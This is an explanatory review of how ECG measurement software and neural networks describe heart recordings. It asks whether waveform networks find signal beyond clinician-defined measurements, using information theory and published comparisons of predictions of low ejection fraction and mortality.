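# Learned and clinician-defined features in ECG models: do neural networks find signal that people cannot describe?

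## The electrocardiogram and the two ways to describe it

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin, usually for ten seconds. It is the most common diagnostic test in cardiology. Computers have read ECGs since the late 1950s, for most of that time roughly as a cardiologist would. Software measures the waves that clinicians have named and applies rules to the resulting list of numbers, called the measurement table. More recently, researchers have trained neural networks on the voltage trace itself. Training determines what these waveform networks compute from the trace, and the numbers they compute internally are called learned features.

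Some of these networks estimate things that cardiologists cannot read from a tracing, such as a patient's age. This could mean that the waveform contains hidden signal, which is information about the outcome that is absent from the table. The network may instead combine the familiar measurements more effectively than older models did, or it may rely on a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label for reasons unrelated to the heart condition. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing how software produces each description, because both discard information.

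### What the leads record

At rest, a heart muscle cell has a negative voltage relative to its surroundings. A passing electrical signal reverses that voltage (depolarization), the cell contracts, and the resting voltage returns (repolarization). *Deep neural networks learn by using human-selected electrocardiogram features and novel features* (Attia, Lerman and Friedman, 2021) describes the ECG as the sum of all these changes in space and time.

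A lead is a pair of electrodes, or one electrode paired with a combination of others, and it records the voltage between the two. Willem Einthoven, who developed the ECG in the 1890s, treated the whole heart as a single arrow that changes length and direction from moment to moment, the heart vector. Kligfield, Gettes and colleagues (2007), in *Recommendations for the standardization and interpretation of the electrocardiogram*, give the later version of this model, in which each lead has a vector too. The lead's voltage at any instant is then

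V = |H| |L| cos θ

where H is the heart vector, L is the lead vector (its length and direction depend on the shape and tissues of the torso) and θ is the angle between them. When the two are at right angles the lead records zero, however active the heart is.

A standard ECG uses electrodes on the four limbs and at six positions across the chest to produce 12 leads: I, II, III, aVR, aVL and aVF from the limbs, and V1 to V6 from the chest. Only eight are independent, so most machines record I, II and the chest leads and calculate the other four (for example, III = II − I and aVF = II − I/2). Some network designers therefore leave those four out, as in *Artificial intelligence-estimated biological heart age using a 12-lead electrocardiogram predicts mortality*.

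Each heartbeat produces a similar sequence of deflections. The small P wave comes from the activation of the atria, the upper chambers. The tall, narrow QRS complex comes from the activation of the ventricles, the lower chambers that do most of the pumping. Q is a downward deflection at the start of the complex, R is an upward one, and S is a downward one after R. The broad T wave comes from the ventricles' recovery.

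Clinicians describe these waves mostly with intervals, amplitudes and axes. An interval is the time between two landmarks. The PR interval runs from the start of P to the start of the QRS complex, the QT interval from the start of the QRS complex to the end of T, and the RR interval from one beat to the next. An amplitude is the height or depth of a wave. The electrical axis is the average direction of the heart vector during a wave, measured as an angle in the vertical plane that the limb leads cover. These measurements all have some physiological meaning. For instance, the QT interval spans the activation and recovery of the ventricles, and *QTcNet* notes that both shortened and lengthened QT intervals are associated with life-threatening rhythm disturbances.

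### From recording to measurement table

*The development and validation of an easy to use automatic QT-interval algorithm* notes that details of commercial ECG algorithms are often unavailable to users. GE's 12SL program is a partial exception because GE Healthcare's *Marquette 12SL ECG Analysis Program Physician's Guide* (2019) describes its method step by step.

The program works on 500 samples per second, after filters have removed slow baseline drift, mains hum and frequencies above 150 Hz. According to Kligfield and colleagues, most of the diagnostic information in an adult ECG lies below 100 Hz, but researchers have detected faint components as high as 500 Hz. A recording at 500 samples per second cannot represent anything above 250 Hz. This loss affects both descriptions equally, because the "raw" waveform given to a network normally comes from the same digital file.

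12SL then detects heartbeats. It isolates the middle frequencies typical of a QRS complex, adds the result across all 12 leads and registers a beat when the sum crosses a threshold. The threshold rises for the next 200 milliseconds (ms) so that the T wave does not count as another beat. The first beat serves as a template. The program groups later beats of the same shape with it and slides each one against the template to find the best alignment in time. A beat with a different shape starts a new group.

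The program measures the waves in only one group of beats, the group that starts highest in the heart's conduction system (the tissue that carries the signal from the atria down to the ventricles). This group doesn't have to be the largest, and three beats are enough. An early beat that starts in the ventricles therefore doesn't affect the measured wave shapes, although a separate rhythm analysis still covers the full ten seconds.

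The program builds the median beat from the chosen group. It superimposes the aligned beats and takes the middle voltage at each instant in each lead. GE Healthcare illustrates the benefit with the voltages 0, 5, 10, 15 and 100, which have a median of 10 but a mean of 26 because of one outlier. The method suppresses noise very well, but it also suppresses real differences between beats. Kligfield and colleagues accept this loss for routine use, but add that software may need to keep the individual beats for special purposes, such as detecting T waves that alternate in shape from one beat to the next. P waves remain in the median beat only if they keep a fixed distance from the QRS complex.

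Next the program finds the onset and end of each wave. It first finds the QRS onset, where the slope changes most abruptly, then the QRS end, the T end and finally the P wave, if there is one. It compares all 12 leads at once and takes the earliest onset and the latest end in any of them, because an interval measured from a single lead tends to be too short. Because of the cosine in the formula above, a lead at right angles to the heart vector stays flat while the ventricles are already active.

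The program calculates durations and intervals by subtraction. It also corrects the QT interval for heart rate, because QT shortens as the heart speeds up. The corrected value depends on the formula. Bazett's formula divides QT by the square root of the RR interval in seconds, and Fridericia's divides it by the cube root. At 75 beats per minute, a QT interval of 400 ms becomes 447 ms with Bazett's formula and 431 ms with Fridericia's.

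The program measures amplitudes and areas in each lead separately. It marks the points where the median beat crosses the baseline and treats the stretch between two crossings as a candidate wave. It does not label a candidate whose area is below 160 microvolt-milliseconds. A triangular deflection 10 ms wide must therefore peak at 32 microvolts or more to be labelled, which is about a third of a millimetre on standard ECG paper. The program does not treat a notch in the R wave as a separate wave if the notch never reaches the baseline. For the ST segment, the stretch between the QRS complex and the T wave, it records three voltages: one at the end of the QRS complex and two at fixed fractions of the RR interval after it.

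Tables may also include slopes, but two T waves with the same height, width, area and slope can have different outlines, and their entries in the table would be identical. Ten seconds of 12-lead ECG at 500 samples per second contains 60,000 voltages, whereas the table that Attia and colleagues used had 245 entries.

### Where the tables disagree

Measurement tables differ between programs. GE takes the median of the aligned beats, whereas Philips (2022) averages them. The open-source program ECGDeli measures every beat and then reports the median and the spread across beats, so its table keeps some beat-to-beat variation. *Interpretable detection of left ventricular hypertrophy using commercial ECG features* reports 782 columns in the 12SL table for one public dataset, 702 in the table from the University of Glasgow's program and 529 in ECGDeli's.

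Even columns with the same name contain different numbers, because the end of the QRS complex and the end of the T wave have no precise medical definition and each manufacturer has engineered its own. *Comparison of automated interval measurements by widely used algorithms in digital electrocardiographs* (Kligfield, Badilini and colleagues, 2018) compared seven manufacturers' algorithms on the same 800 ECGs. Average QRS duration differed between algorithms by up to 8.1 ms and average QT interval by up to 9.3 ms. The paper calls these differences clinically small, which is fair for a single patient's diagnosis. But a change of software can shift the average QT interval about as much as moxifloxacin, an antibiotic that lengthens it. Healthy volunteers in the dataset who were taking the drug had an average QT interval 10.3 to 11.8 ms longer than that of other healthy volunteers.

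The disagreement is also larger in patients for whom accurate measurement matters most. In people with type 2 long QT syndrome, an inherited disorder of the heart's electrical recovery, two algorithms' measurements of the same person's QT interval differed by 12.6 ms on average, with a standard deviation of 17.2 ms.

Automated programs measure small waves less reliably than large ones. In *Inter-System Agreement on P-Wave Measures Across Four Automated ECG Interpretation Algorithms*, Gjika, Sbrollini and colleagues found that all four programs underestimated the P wave's duration, by an average of 8.1 to 14.4 ms compared with careful manual annotation. The programs agreed much better on the P wave's amplitude and axis, which depend less on where the wave begins and ends. The team chose mostly odd-shaped P waves (100 of the 140 ECGs), so the errors are probably larger than in routine practice.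 On a broader dataset, Strodthoff, Mehari and colleagues (2023), in *PTB-XL+, a comprehensive electrocardiographic feature dataset*, found correlations above 0.9 between the 12SL and Glasgow programs for most standard amplitudes and intervals in individual leads. These two programs agreed least on second R and S waves within the same complex.

Other errors occur before any software runs. If a technician places the V1 and V2 electrodes too high on the chest, the R wave in those leads shrinks by about 0.1 millivolts per rib space. This distorts both the waveform and the table of measurements, whereas a misplaced wave boundary distorts only the table. A network trained on the waveform might therefore predict some outcome better than a model that uses the table because it avoids the table's measurement errors, without detecting any new biology.

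### From recording to learned features

A convolutional neural network has no step that locates waves. Its basic operation is to slide a short filter, a set of weights, along the trace. The network in *Automatic diagnosis of the 12-lead ECG using a deep neural network*, which detects six rhythm and conduction abnormalities, is a convenient example. Its input is 4,096 samples per lead at 400 samples per second, and its filters are 16 samples long. Leaving aside a rescaling step, one filter in the first layer computes at each position t

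y(t) = max(0, b + Σₗ Σₖ wₗₖ xₗ(t + k))

where xₗ is the voltage in lead l, k runs from 0 to 15, and the weights w and the constant b are what training adjusts. A filter whose weights run from negative to positive gives a large output wherever the voltage climbs steeply. Another might respond to a notch. The first layer has 64 such filters, and nobody chooses their weights. They start out random, and training repeatedly compares the network's output with the correct labels and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

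Later layers apply filters to the outputs of earlier ones. Between blocks of layers, the network keeps only one in four time points, so filters of the same length cover more of the recording. A 16-sample filter initially spans 40 ms, less than a QRS complex. It spans 160 ms after one reduction, 640 ms (most of a heartbeat) after two, and about 2.6 seconds after three. Features at that depth can depend on differences between beats, which the median beat removes.

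This network is also a residual network, a design that He and colleagues introduced for images in 2015. Until then, stacking more layers had made very deep networks worse, according to *Deep Learning for Detecting and Locating Myocardial Infarction by Electrocardiogram*. In a residual network, a skip connection carries a block's input x past the block's layers and adds it to their output F(x), so the block outputs F(x) + x. A block whose layers don't improve the result can then leave its input nearly unchanged.

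The networks that Attia and colleagues examined, from the Mayo Clinic in the United States, take 5,000 samples from each of 12 leads. Eight layers filter the signal in time and one more combines the leads, according to the description in *Age prediction from 12-lead electrocardiograms using deep learning*. What comes out is 640 learned features. A final set of fully connected layers, in which every unit receives every feature, turns these into a prediction. The Mayo group trained one such network to estimate age and another to classify sex, and the two designs are identical apart from the last output step. (A variational autoencoder, by contrast, learns to compress a heartbeat into a few numbers and redraw it from them, without needing an outcome at all.)

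No one tells the network at any stage that P waves exist. The drawback is that its 640 features have no names or units, and some tasks that are trivial with a table of measurements become awkward. Most of the errors in *Automatic diagnosis of the 12-lead ECG using a deep neural network* involved intervals close to a diagnostic cut-off, such as labelling a rhythm abnormally slow when the heart rate was just above 50. With a measured heart rate, a one-line rule can apply the cut-off. Training a network specifically to reproduce the table does not fully solve the problem either. Abuzied, Abd-Eltawab and colleagues (2025) did this in *ECGXtract*, with 12SL's measurements as the target, and reached an average correlation of 0.80 for measurements that span all leads.

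### Outcomes and scores

Researchers often train models to predict age and sex, which doctors can learn without an ECG, because nearly every hospital record contains them. This provides hundreds of thousands of recordings with reliable labels. The gap between a person's "ECG age" and true age may also carry medical information. *Prediction of Atrial Fibrillation Risk Through the Integration of Genetic Information* uses that gap to help estimate who will develop atrial fibrillation, a rhythm in which the atria quiver instead of contracting together. An episode is usually easy to see on the ECG because regular P waves disappear and the RR intervals become irregular, but predicting the condition from a recording in normal rhythm is much harder.

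Left ventricular ejection fraction (LVEF) is the share of its blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. A low LVEF, which studies define with cut-offs between about 35% and 50%, means the ventricle is pumping weakly. Doctors normally measure LVEF with ultrasound, and no standard ECG measurement defines it, so detecting a low LVEF from an ECG is a natural test for learned features. *Physicians and Machine-Learning Algorithm Performance in Predicting Left-Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* tested six physicians and a residual network on this task.

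The remaining outcomes are death from any cause, within days or over years, and sudden cardiac death. Sudden cardiac death is an unexpected death from a heart cause, typically within an hour of the first symptoms and often because the ventricles begin to beat chaotically. It is rare in any given year, so there are few cases for training models.

Three scores recur in the evidence. The usual one for yes-or-no outcomes is the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random case above a random non-case. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *Deep Learning Algorithms for Estimation of Demographic and Anthropometric Features from Electrocardiograms*, a network reached an AUC of 0.947 for sex, which means it ranked a random man and a random woman in the correct order about 95 times in 100.

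For numerical outcomes such as age, mean absolute error is the average gap between the predicted and true values. *Electrocardiogram derived heart age models agreement, accuracy and predictive ability* (Panthalanickal Vijayakumar, Wilsgaard and colleagues, 2026) tested three networks that predict age on 7,108 people in Tromsø, Norway, and found errors of 6.8, 7.8 and 6.4 years. These are only modestly better than guessing the average age for everyone, which would have given an error of roughly eight or nine years, since the ages in the sample had a standard deviation of 10.4 years.

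R-squared (R²) builds that comparison in. It is

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

where yᵢ is the true value, ŷᵢ the prediction and ȳ the average of the true values. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Attia and colleagues found that the largest R-wave amplitude, the single measurement most closely tied to age, had an R² of 0.13: it accounted for 13% of the variation in age.

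A constant error also lowers R², but it doesn't change a correlation. In Tromsø, the Mayo network's age estimates had a correlation of 0.72 with true age, which squares to 0.52. But the estimates were also 4.4 years too low on average, and including that error reduces R² to about 0.33.

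## What it means for a network to use signal the measurements miss

When a waveform network predicts an outcome better than a model that uses the measurement table, saying that it has found something new in the ECG could mean three things: the signal is absent from the table, cardiologists do not see it, or nobody could put it into words even after studying it. Each claim needs its own evidence, but writers often conflate them. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs*, a review, states that a routine ECG carries information about the heart's structure "that a human reader cannot extract from the same tracing". Its evidence is a network that detected an LVEF of 35% or less with an AUC of 0.93, which measures the network's performance but not that of human readers.

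### Absent, unseen or indescribable

A signal can be present in the software's table of measurements but too small for a person to detect by hand. For *Explaining deep neural networks for knowledge discovery in electrocardiogram analysis*, two experienced cardiologists measured twenty ECGs by hand. Even after correction for constant bias, one cardiologist's QT intervals were off by 15.8 ms on average. Manual readings of R-wave height were off by about 50 microvolts, or half a millimetre on paper. If a 5 ms difference in QT mattered, a model could pick it up from the software's table, but these cardiologists would miss it. Conversely, a cardiologist may immediately notice a notch in the R wave that GE's program does not list.

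Raghunath, Ulloa Cerna and colleagues (2019), in *Deep neural networks can predict mortality from 12-lead electrocardiogram voltage data*, trained a network to predict death within a year, and it worked even on ECGs that physicians had read as normal. They then showed three cardiologists 401 pairs of these normal ECGs. The patients in each pair matched in age and sex, but only one died within a year. The cardiologists identified the patient who died 55% to 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The cardiologists then studied 240 other pairs with the outcomes marked and repeated the test, scoring between 50% and 75%.

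The paper concludes that cardiologists generally could not see the patterns, which is fair for the group. But a person guessing on 401 pairs would rarely score above 55%, so the cardiologist who scored 68% and the one who scored 75% after practice were detecting some difference. The researchers chose only pairs the network had classified correctly, so the test does not measure how far cardiologists trail the network on ordinary patients. It also does not show that the signal is indescribable. The cardiologists studied labelled examples, but nobody pointed to a pattern and checked whether they could learn to recognise it.

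### The vocabulary can grow

Attia and colleagues call the standard measurements a vocabulary. Whether a signal is missing depends on the vocabulary in use, and cardiologists have extended theirs before. One example is early repolarization, a notch or slur (a gradual bend instead of a sharp corner) at the end of the QRS complex. According to *The early repolarization pattern* (Macfarlane and colleagues, 2015), the term had been in use for more than 50 years, and doctors considered the pattern benign until 2008, when researchers linked it to cardiac arrest from otherwise unexplained chaotic beating of the ventricles. Confusion over the definition followed. The consensus definition requires a measurement called Jp, taken at the peak of the notch or the onset of the slur.

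Software can measure such shapes too. *ECG Parameters for Malignant Ventricular Arrhythmias* describes an algorithm that classifies each lead as notched, discrete, slurred or negative, or as indeterminate if none fits. *Automatic diagnosis of strict left bundle branch block using a wavelet-based approach* defines a notch arithmetically. Its algorithm transforms the trace into a signal that crosses zero wherever the trace has a peak or a trough. It counts three crossings in a row as a notch if the trace has the same sign at all three, as when a peak, a dip and another peak all lie above the baseline. A slur has no peak of its own, so the algorithm looks for slurs by applying the same test to the transformed signal. Either result could become a column in the table.

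The phrase "cardiologists do not see it" is also ambiguous, because they may see a shape for years without knowing that it matters. Gussak, George and colleagues (2008) recall in *ECG Phenomena of the Early Ventricular Repolarization in the 21 Century* that, for decades until 1992, doctors dismissed as harmless the ECG changes typical of Brugada syndrome, a disorder that can cause sudden death.

Scientific American's *AI found a hidden heart-risk signal in 100-year-old ECG technology* reports that a team led by Ziad Obermeyer used a neural network to find a subtle slurring in lead aVL that no one had described before. The team turned it into two numbers that anyone can calculate from an ordinary ECG. Each number has an AUC of around 0.60 for sudden cardiac death, compared with 0.84 for the full network, according to the peer-review file of *An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered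 via deep learning* (2026). The network uses much more than the slurring, and Scientific American reports that many of the features it relies on were already familiar to cardiologists.

The vocabulary needs some limit, because researchers could otherwise add the network's own risk score to the table as another column, and the gap would disappear without anyone understanding more about the heart. A new entry should be something a clinician can define and others can compute without the network.

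The remaining claim is that no words could ever describe the signal. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and machines have different concepts and that people will need to coin words for the machines' concepts. In their view, a useful new word is general enough to reuse and specific enough to be precise. Their demonstrations involve language models, not ECGs, but their argument implies that signal that seems indescribable may often just not have been named yet. No experiment can prove that a signal is indescribable, because none can rule out every future vocabulary. A signal might also consist of hundreds of small patterns, each easy to describe but almost useless alone, so that a full description would be too long for anyone to use.

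### The gap in bits

Only the claim about the table has an exact mathematical form. Let X be the waveform, T the table and Y the outcome, such as whether the patient has a disease. Information theory measures uncertainty about Y in bits, using the entropy H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y). The mutual information I(Y; X) is how much knowing X reduces that uncertainty on average.

Software computes T from X by fixed rules. Beer, Eini-Porat and colleagues (2020), in *Using deep networks for scientific discovery in physiological signals*, start from the same assumption when they look for what a network learns "over and above" known features. A theorem called the data processing inequality then applies: no computation on X can increase its information about Y. So I(Y; T) cannot exceed I(Y; X), and the difference between them is the conditional mutual information:

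I(Y; X | T) = I(Y; X) − I(Y; T) = H(Y | T) − H(Y | X)

The vertical bar means "given". H(Y | T) is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once we know the table, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the waveform. The hidden signal, I(Y; X | T), is therefore the information about the outcome that the waveform adds to the table. It is zero only if, among people with identical tables, the remaining detail in the waveform is unrelated to the outcome.

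The assumption that T comes only from X can fail in practice. Raghunath and colleagues used a table that included 30 diagnostic labels from clinical reports. A physician who writes such a report may know the patient's history, so the labels can contain information that isn't in the waveform.

### A toy example

Suppose the QRS complex comes in two equally common shapes, sharp and slurred, and that both give identical table entries. The disease affects 2% of people with the sharp shape and 6% of people with the slurred one. In a group of 10,000:

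| QRS shape | People | With disease | Without disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 5,000 | 100 | 4,900 |
| Slurred | 5,000 | 300 | 4,700 |

The best possible table model gives everyone a risk of 4%. It cannot rank anyone above anyone else, so its AUC is 0.5.

A waveform model can assign a risk of 2% for the sharp shape or 6% for the slurred shape. A random person with the disease has the slurred shape with probability 300/400 = 0.75, and a random person without it has the sharp shape with probability 4,900/9,600 ≈ 0.51. The model ranks the pair correctly when both are true, which has a probability of about 0.383. They share a shape with probability 0.495, and a tie counts as half, so the AUC is 0.383 + 0.495/2 ≈ 0.63.

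The uncertainty given the table is the entropy of a 4% risk, 0.2423 bits. The uncertainty given the waveform is the average of the entropies for 2% and 6%, (0.1414 + 0.3274)/2 = 0.2344 bits. The gap is only about 0.008 bits, even though the shape triples the risk, because the disease is rare and the table leaves just 0.24 bits of uncertainty. The shape removes about 3% of that.

Now suppose the shape has nothing to do with the heart. A hospital has two ECG machines, and one has a filter that smooths the QRS complex without changing the table entries. That machine is in the emergency department, where 6% of patients have the disease, and the other is in an outpatient clinic, where 2% do. Each records 5,000 people. The counts are the same as before, so the AUC is still 0.63 and the gap is still 0.008 bits. The formula uses only the probabilities of X, T and Y, not the reasons they are related.

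If the slurring came from the machine and the hospital swapped the machines, the model would give the higher risk to the clinic's patients, and its AUC would fall to 0.37, worse than chance. If the slurring came from the heart, the swap would change nothing. A gap measured only on recordings made before the swap therefore cannot show whether the model is using biology or a shortcut.

### Why a measured gap can mislead

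Researchers cannot observe I(Y; X | T) directly. They train one model on the table and another on the waveform, then compare the two on new recordings. Suppose they score each model by log loss, the average of −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. Apart from chance variation,

measured gap = I(Y; X | T) + e_T − e_X

where e_T is the amount by which the table model falls short of the best possible model for that table, and e_X is the network's shortfall on the waveform. Neither can be negative. Most ECG studies report AUC, which does not split up this neatly, but the same shortfalls affect it.

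Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define usable information as the improvement in log loss that a given family of models can achieve with an input. Up to a scaling factor, R² for linear regression is a special case. An encrypted message contains all the information in the original text, but a reader who cannot decrypt it learns nothing. Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through computation. A feature creates no information, as *Data Checklist* (2024) puts it, but can make existing information easier to use. A measurement table can therefore be more useful to a particular model than the waveform it came from. An ECG comparison comes closest to measuring usable conditional information, which *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes as the information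 in one variable that a model can use beyond what another provides.

Using too few measurements is the simplest way to get a misleading gap. Besides its diagnostic labels, the table of Raghunath and colleagues had only nine numbers, which covered heart rate, intervals and axes. They took the network's better score as a sign that it had identified novel patterns. But their table had no wave amplitudes, so a network could have gained an advantage from the height of the R wave, which is not a novel pattern. *Simple models vs. deep learning in detecting low ejection fraction* examines whether simpler methods can match deep learning on complex ECG tasks.

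Using a linear model on the table can also create a gap by increasing e_T. Short and long QT intervals are both dangerous, so suppose the risk is 6% at either extreme and 2% in the middle, with equal numbers of patients at the two extremes. The best straight line through those risks is flat, so the linear model cannot use the signal in the table. Raghunath and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting an ensemble of decision trees, which can represent such curves.

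Too little training data has the opposite effect, because it increases e_X and can hide a real signal. Beer and colleagues had 8,482 recordings, only 771 of which showed atrial fibrillation. Their plain waveform network detected it with 89.8% accuracy, while a simple network that used 15 hand-made features reached 95.5%. The waveform can't contain less information than features computed from it, so the waveform network had failed to learn some of that information. Small test sets also add noise. In the toy example, 1,000 test recordings would include about 40 people with the disease, and chance would typically shift the measured gap by about 0.005 bits, more than half its true size.

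Measurement error is harder to classify. In *An ECG–PPG Physiological Signal Emulator for Calibration and Validation*, researchers fed a commercial ECG device artificial heartbeats of the same shape at different amplitudes. As the amplitude rose from 0.5 to 2 millivolts, the device's reported QRS duration rose from 82.5 to 104.1 ms. If a network predicts better than the table because it avoids such errors, its advantage counts as hidden signal by the definition above, since the accurate duration is in X and not in T, even though QRS duration is an established measurement.

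Attia and colleagues list possible reasons why the measurements could not explain part of their networks' output. The networks may have found features that experts sense but cannot define, the standard definitions may be too imprecise, or the networks may have learned false associations.

### Which test addresses which problem

| Problem | Effect on the measured gap | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Too few measurements | Too large | Repeat the comparison with a fuller table |
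| Linear model on the table | Too large | Fit a flexible model to the same table |
| Too little data for the network | Too small | Train on more recordings, or give the network the table as well as the waveform |
| Measurement error | Larger, with no new pattern | Add a second program's measurements of the same recordings and see whether the gap shrinks |
| Shortcut | Larger, for reasons unrelated to the heart | Test the network at other hospitals and on other machines, and on an outcome that it should predict poorly if it has learned the claimed mechanism |

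Researchers can also train a student model to reproduce the network's output from the tabulated measurements, or try to rebuild the measurements from the network's learned features. Both tests show how much the learned features and the measurements overlap, but neither distinguishes an unnamed heart signal from a shortcut. Penalising a network for using known measurements helps isolate what else it can learn.

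People may still be able to describe signal that the measurements miss, but they first need a way to see it. Researchers can compress the heartbeat into a few numbers and redraw it while varying each one, or alter a real ECG step by step until the network's predicted risk rises. A cardiologist can then try to name the change in the waveform, and a programmer can try to measure it.

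## Predictions from measurements and from raw waveforms compared

The most direct way to look for hidden signal is to compare predictions from a model given a table of ECG measurements with those from a neural network given the raw waveform. Researchers have done this for low LVEF, death, sudden cardiac death, age and a range of diagnoses. The network usually predicts better, often by a small margin, but in some comparisons the measurement-based model does better. The result depends heavily on what the table contains and how well each model has learned its task.

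Most of the table models are ensembles of decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether QRS duration exceeds 120 ms, to reach a prediction. XGBoost, the most common program in these studies, adds trees one at a time and fits each new tree to the remaining errors.

### Low ejection fraction

In *Simple Models Versus Deep Learning in Detecting Low Ejection Fraction* (2024), Hughes, Somani and colleagues trained models on ECG measurements and on raw waveforms to detect a left ventricular ejection fraction (LVEF) below 35%. They used 40,994 ECGs from Stanford University Medical Center, each with a heart ultrasound within two weeks. Philips software provided 555 measurements per ECG. The test set had 11,518 patients, of whom 1,119 had a low LVEF.

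The network reached an AUC of 0.94 (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 0.94). An ensemble of 50 trees reached 0.92 (0.91 to 0.93) with the 555 measurements, and a linear model reached 0.90 (0.89 to 0.91). The difference between the trees and the network was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), and the paper describes their performance as similar, but the p-value doesn't show that they are equal. The trees rank about 8 in 100 pairs of patients wrongly and the network about 6, so if the difference is real, the network makes about a quarter fewer ranking errors.

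A model with 555 inputs is hard to read even if it is linear, so the team looked for a short list that a clinician could measure by hand. They settled on five measurements:

- the amplitude of the T wave in lead aVR
- the duration of the QRS complex in lead V3
- the QT interval, corrected with Bazett's formula
- the depth of the Q or S wave in lead V3, whichever is deeper
- the heart rate

Logistic regression combines these into a score and converts the score into a risk:

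score = −9.10 + 0.00369 T + 0.0203 D + 0.00673 C − 0.000476 S + 0.0197 R

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

T is the T-wave amplitude in microvolts, D is the QRS duration in milliseconds, C is the corrected QT interval in milliseconds, S is the lowest QRS voltage in V3 in microvolts (a negative number), and R is the heart rate.

For a patient with a T wave in aVR that points down by 200 microvolts (the normal direction), a QRS duration of 90 ms, a corrected QT of 420 ms, an S wave 1,000 microvolts deep and a heart rate of 70 beats per minute, the score is −3.33 and the risk is about 3%. For a patient with a flat T wave in aVR, a QRS duration of 130 ms, a corrected QT of 470 ms, an S wave 2,000 microvolts deep and a heart rate of 90, the score is −0.57 and the risk is 36%. Readers can see how much each measurement contributes to the score.

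This five-measurement formula had an AUC of 0.86 (0.85 to 0.87), and the T wave in aVR alone had an AUC of 0.77. Doctors sometimes screen for heart failure with a blood test called NT-proBNP. Among about 2,100 test patients who had also had that blood test, the formula had an AUC of 0.79 and the blood test had an AUC of 0.77.

An ensemble of trees scored 0.88 with the same five measurements, slightly better than the formula. The network scored 0.06 higher than the trees, but adding the other 550 measurements closed two-thirds of that gap, so most of the network's lead came from information that Philips software already records.

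The team also tested the models on 36,975 patients at Columbia University Irving Medical Center in New York and on 34,280 people in UK Biobank, a research cohort of mostly healthy British volunteers. Only 96 of the volunteers had a low LVEF. Columbia and UK Biobank both used GE's ECG system instead of Philips's.

| Model | Stanford | Columbia | UK Biobank |
|---|---|---|---|
| T wave in aVR alone | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
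| Five measurements, logistic regression | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Five measurements, trees | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Network | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.72 |

Hughes and colleagues conclude that simpler models generalise better to other sites. This held in UK Biobank, where the network did worse than a single T-wave measurement, but not at Columbia, where the network and the formula each lost 0.06 and the network stayed well ahead. The published paper also gives 0.74 for the network in UK Biobank, which doesn't change the ranking.

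The researchers also helped the network by trying eight ways of preparing the signal at each outside site and reporting the one that worked best. They suspect that the UK Biobank machines process the signal in a way they could not identify. A difference in the population is a weaker explanation, because the five measurements still worked there.

The 555-measurement model performed nearly as well as the network at Stanford, but it was tested only there because the other sites did not have the full list of measurements. The evidence that measurement-based models keep their performance at other sites comes from a model that used a shorter list. The study therefore does not show whether the 555-measurement model would have kept its performance in UK Biobank.

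### Death from any cause

Raghunath and colleagues had far more data. Their 2019 preprint covers 1,775,926 ECGs from 397,840 patients of Geisinger, a health system in Pennsylvania. The patient died within a year of 194,845 of those recordings. An XGBoost model received nine measurements and 30 diagnostic labels, and a convolutional network received the voltages. The XGBoost model had an AUC of 0.772 and the network 0.822 on the recordings that had both inputs.

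The researchers then gave both models the patient's age and sex. The table model's score rose to 0.810 and the network's to 0.831, so the gap shrank from 0.050 to 0.021. Both gaps were statistically significant (p < 0.0001 and p = 0.0004).

Sun, Kalmady and colleagues (2023), in *Towards artificial intelligence-based learning health system for population-level mortality prediction using electrocardiograms*, found the same pattern in 1,605,268 ECGs from 244,077 patients at hospitals and emergency departments in Alberta, Canada. They compared a model that used 22 ECG measurements with a residual network that used the raw waveforms. They tested the models of one-year mortality on 89,379 patients, with one randomly chosen ECG per patient, and the 95% confidence intervals on the AUCs were only about ±0.005.

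| Outcome | Table | Network | Table, with age and sex | Network, with age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death within a year, Geisinger | 0.772 | 0.822 | 0.810 | 0.831 |
| Death within 30 days, Alberta | 0.782 | 0.843 | 0.810 | 0.852 |
| Death within a year, Alberta | 0.740 | 0.812 | 0.784 | 0.826 |
| Death within five years, Alberta | 0.746 | 0.798 | 0.812 | 0.828 |

The abstract of Sun and colleagues compares the network's 0.812 for one-year mortality with 0.784 for measurements. The model that scored 0.784 also used age and sex, so the abstract understates the gap between the two ECG inputs, which is 0.072.

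In Alberta, age and sex alone had an AUC of 0.776 for five-year mortality, higher than that of the 22 ECG measurements. A network can estimate both from the trace, but they are harder to estimate from a short list of intervals and axes. Part of the network's advantage was therefore information already on file at the hospital. Adding age and sex to both models reduced the AUC gap between them from 0.052 to 0.016 at five years, but only from 0.061 to 0.042 at 30 days. A larger share of the 30-day advantage therefore came from information other than age and sex.

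The remaining advantage of raw waveforms could still come from features clinicians already know, because the Alberta table of measurements, like Raghunath's, had no wave amplitudes. Two of the five measurements that Hughes and colleagues chose were amplitudes. Neither mortality study shows how well a model given more measurements would have performed.

Raghunath and colleagues put more emphasis on their results for ECGs that physicians had read as normal. On these, the network predicted death within a year with an AUC of 0.805, using only the trace. Among patients with normal readings, median survival was 8 years for those predicted to die within a year and 26 years for the others. Age probably accounts for much of this difference, since across all ECGs the patients predicted to die were 74 years old on average and the others were 58.

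The pairs of normal ECGs that the cardiologists compared avoid that problem. The patients in each pair were matched for age and sex, so the difference between the network's predictions must have come from the traces.

The published version of the study used 2.3 million ECGs. According to the systematic review *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography for predicting mortality and major adverse cardiovascular events*, the study's network reached an AUC of 0.88 overall and 0.85 on ECGs read as normal.

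### Diagnoses, future atrial fibrillation and age

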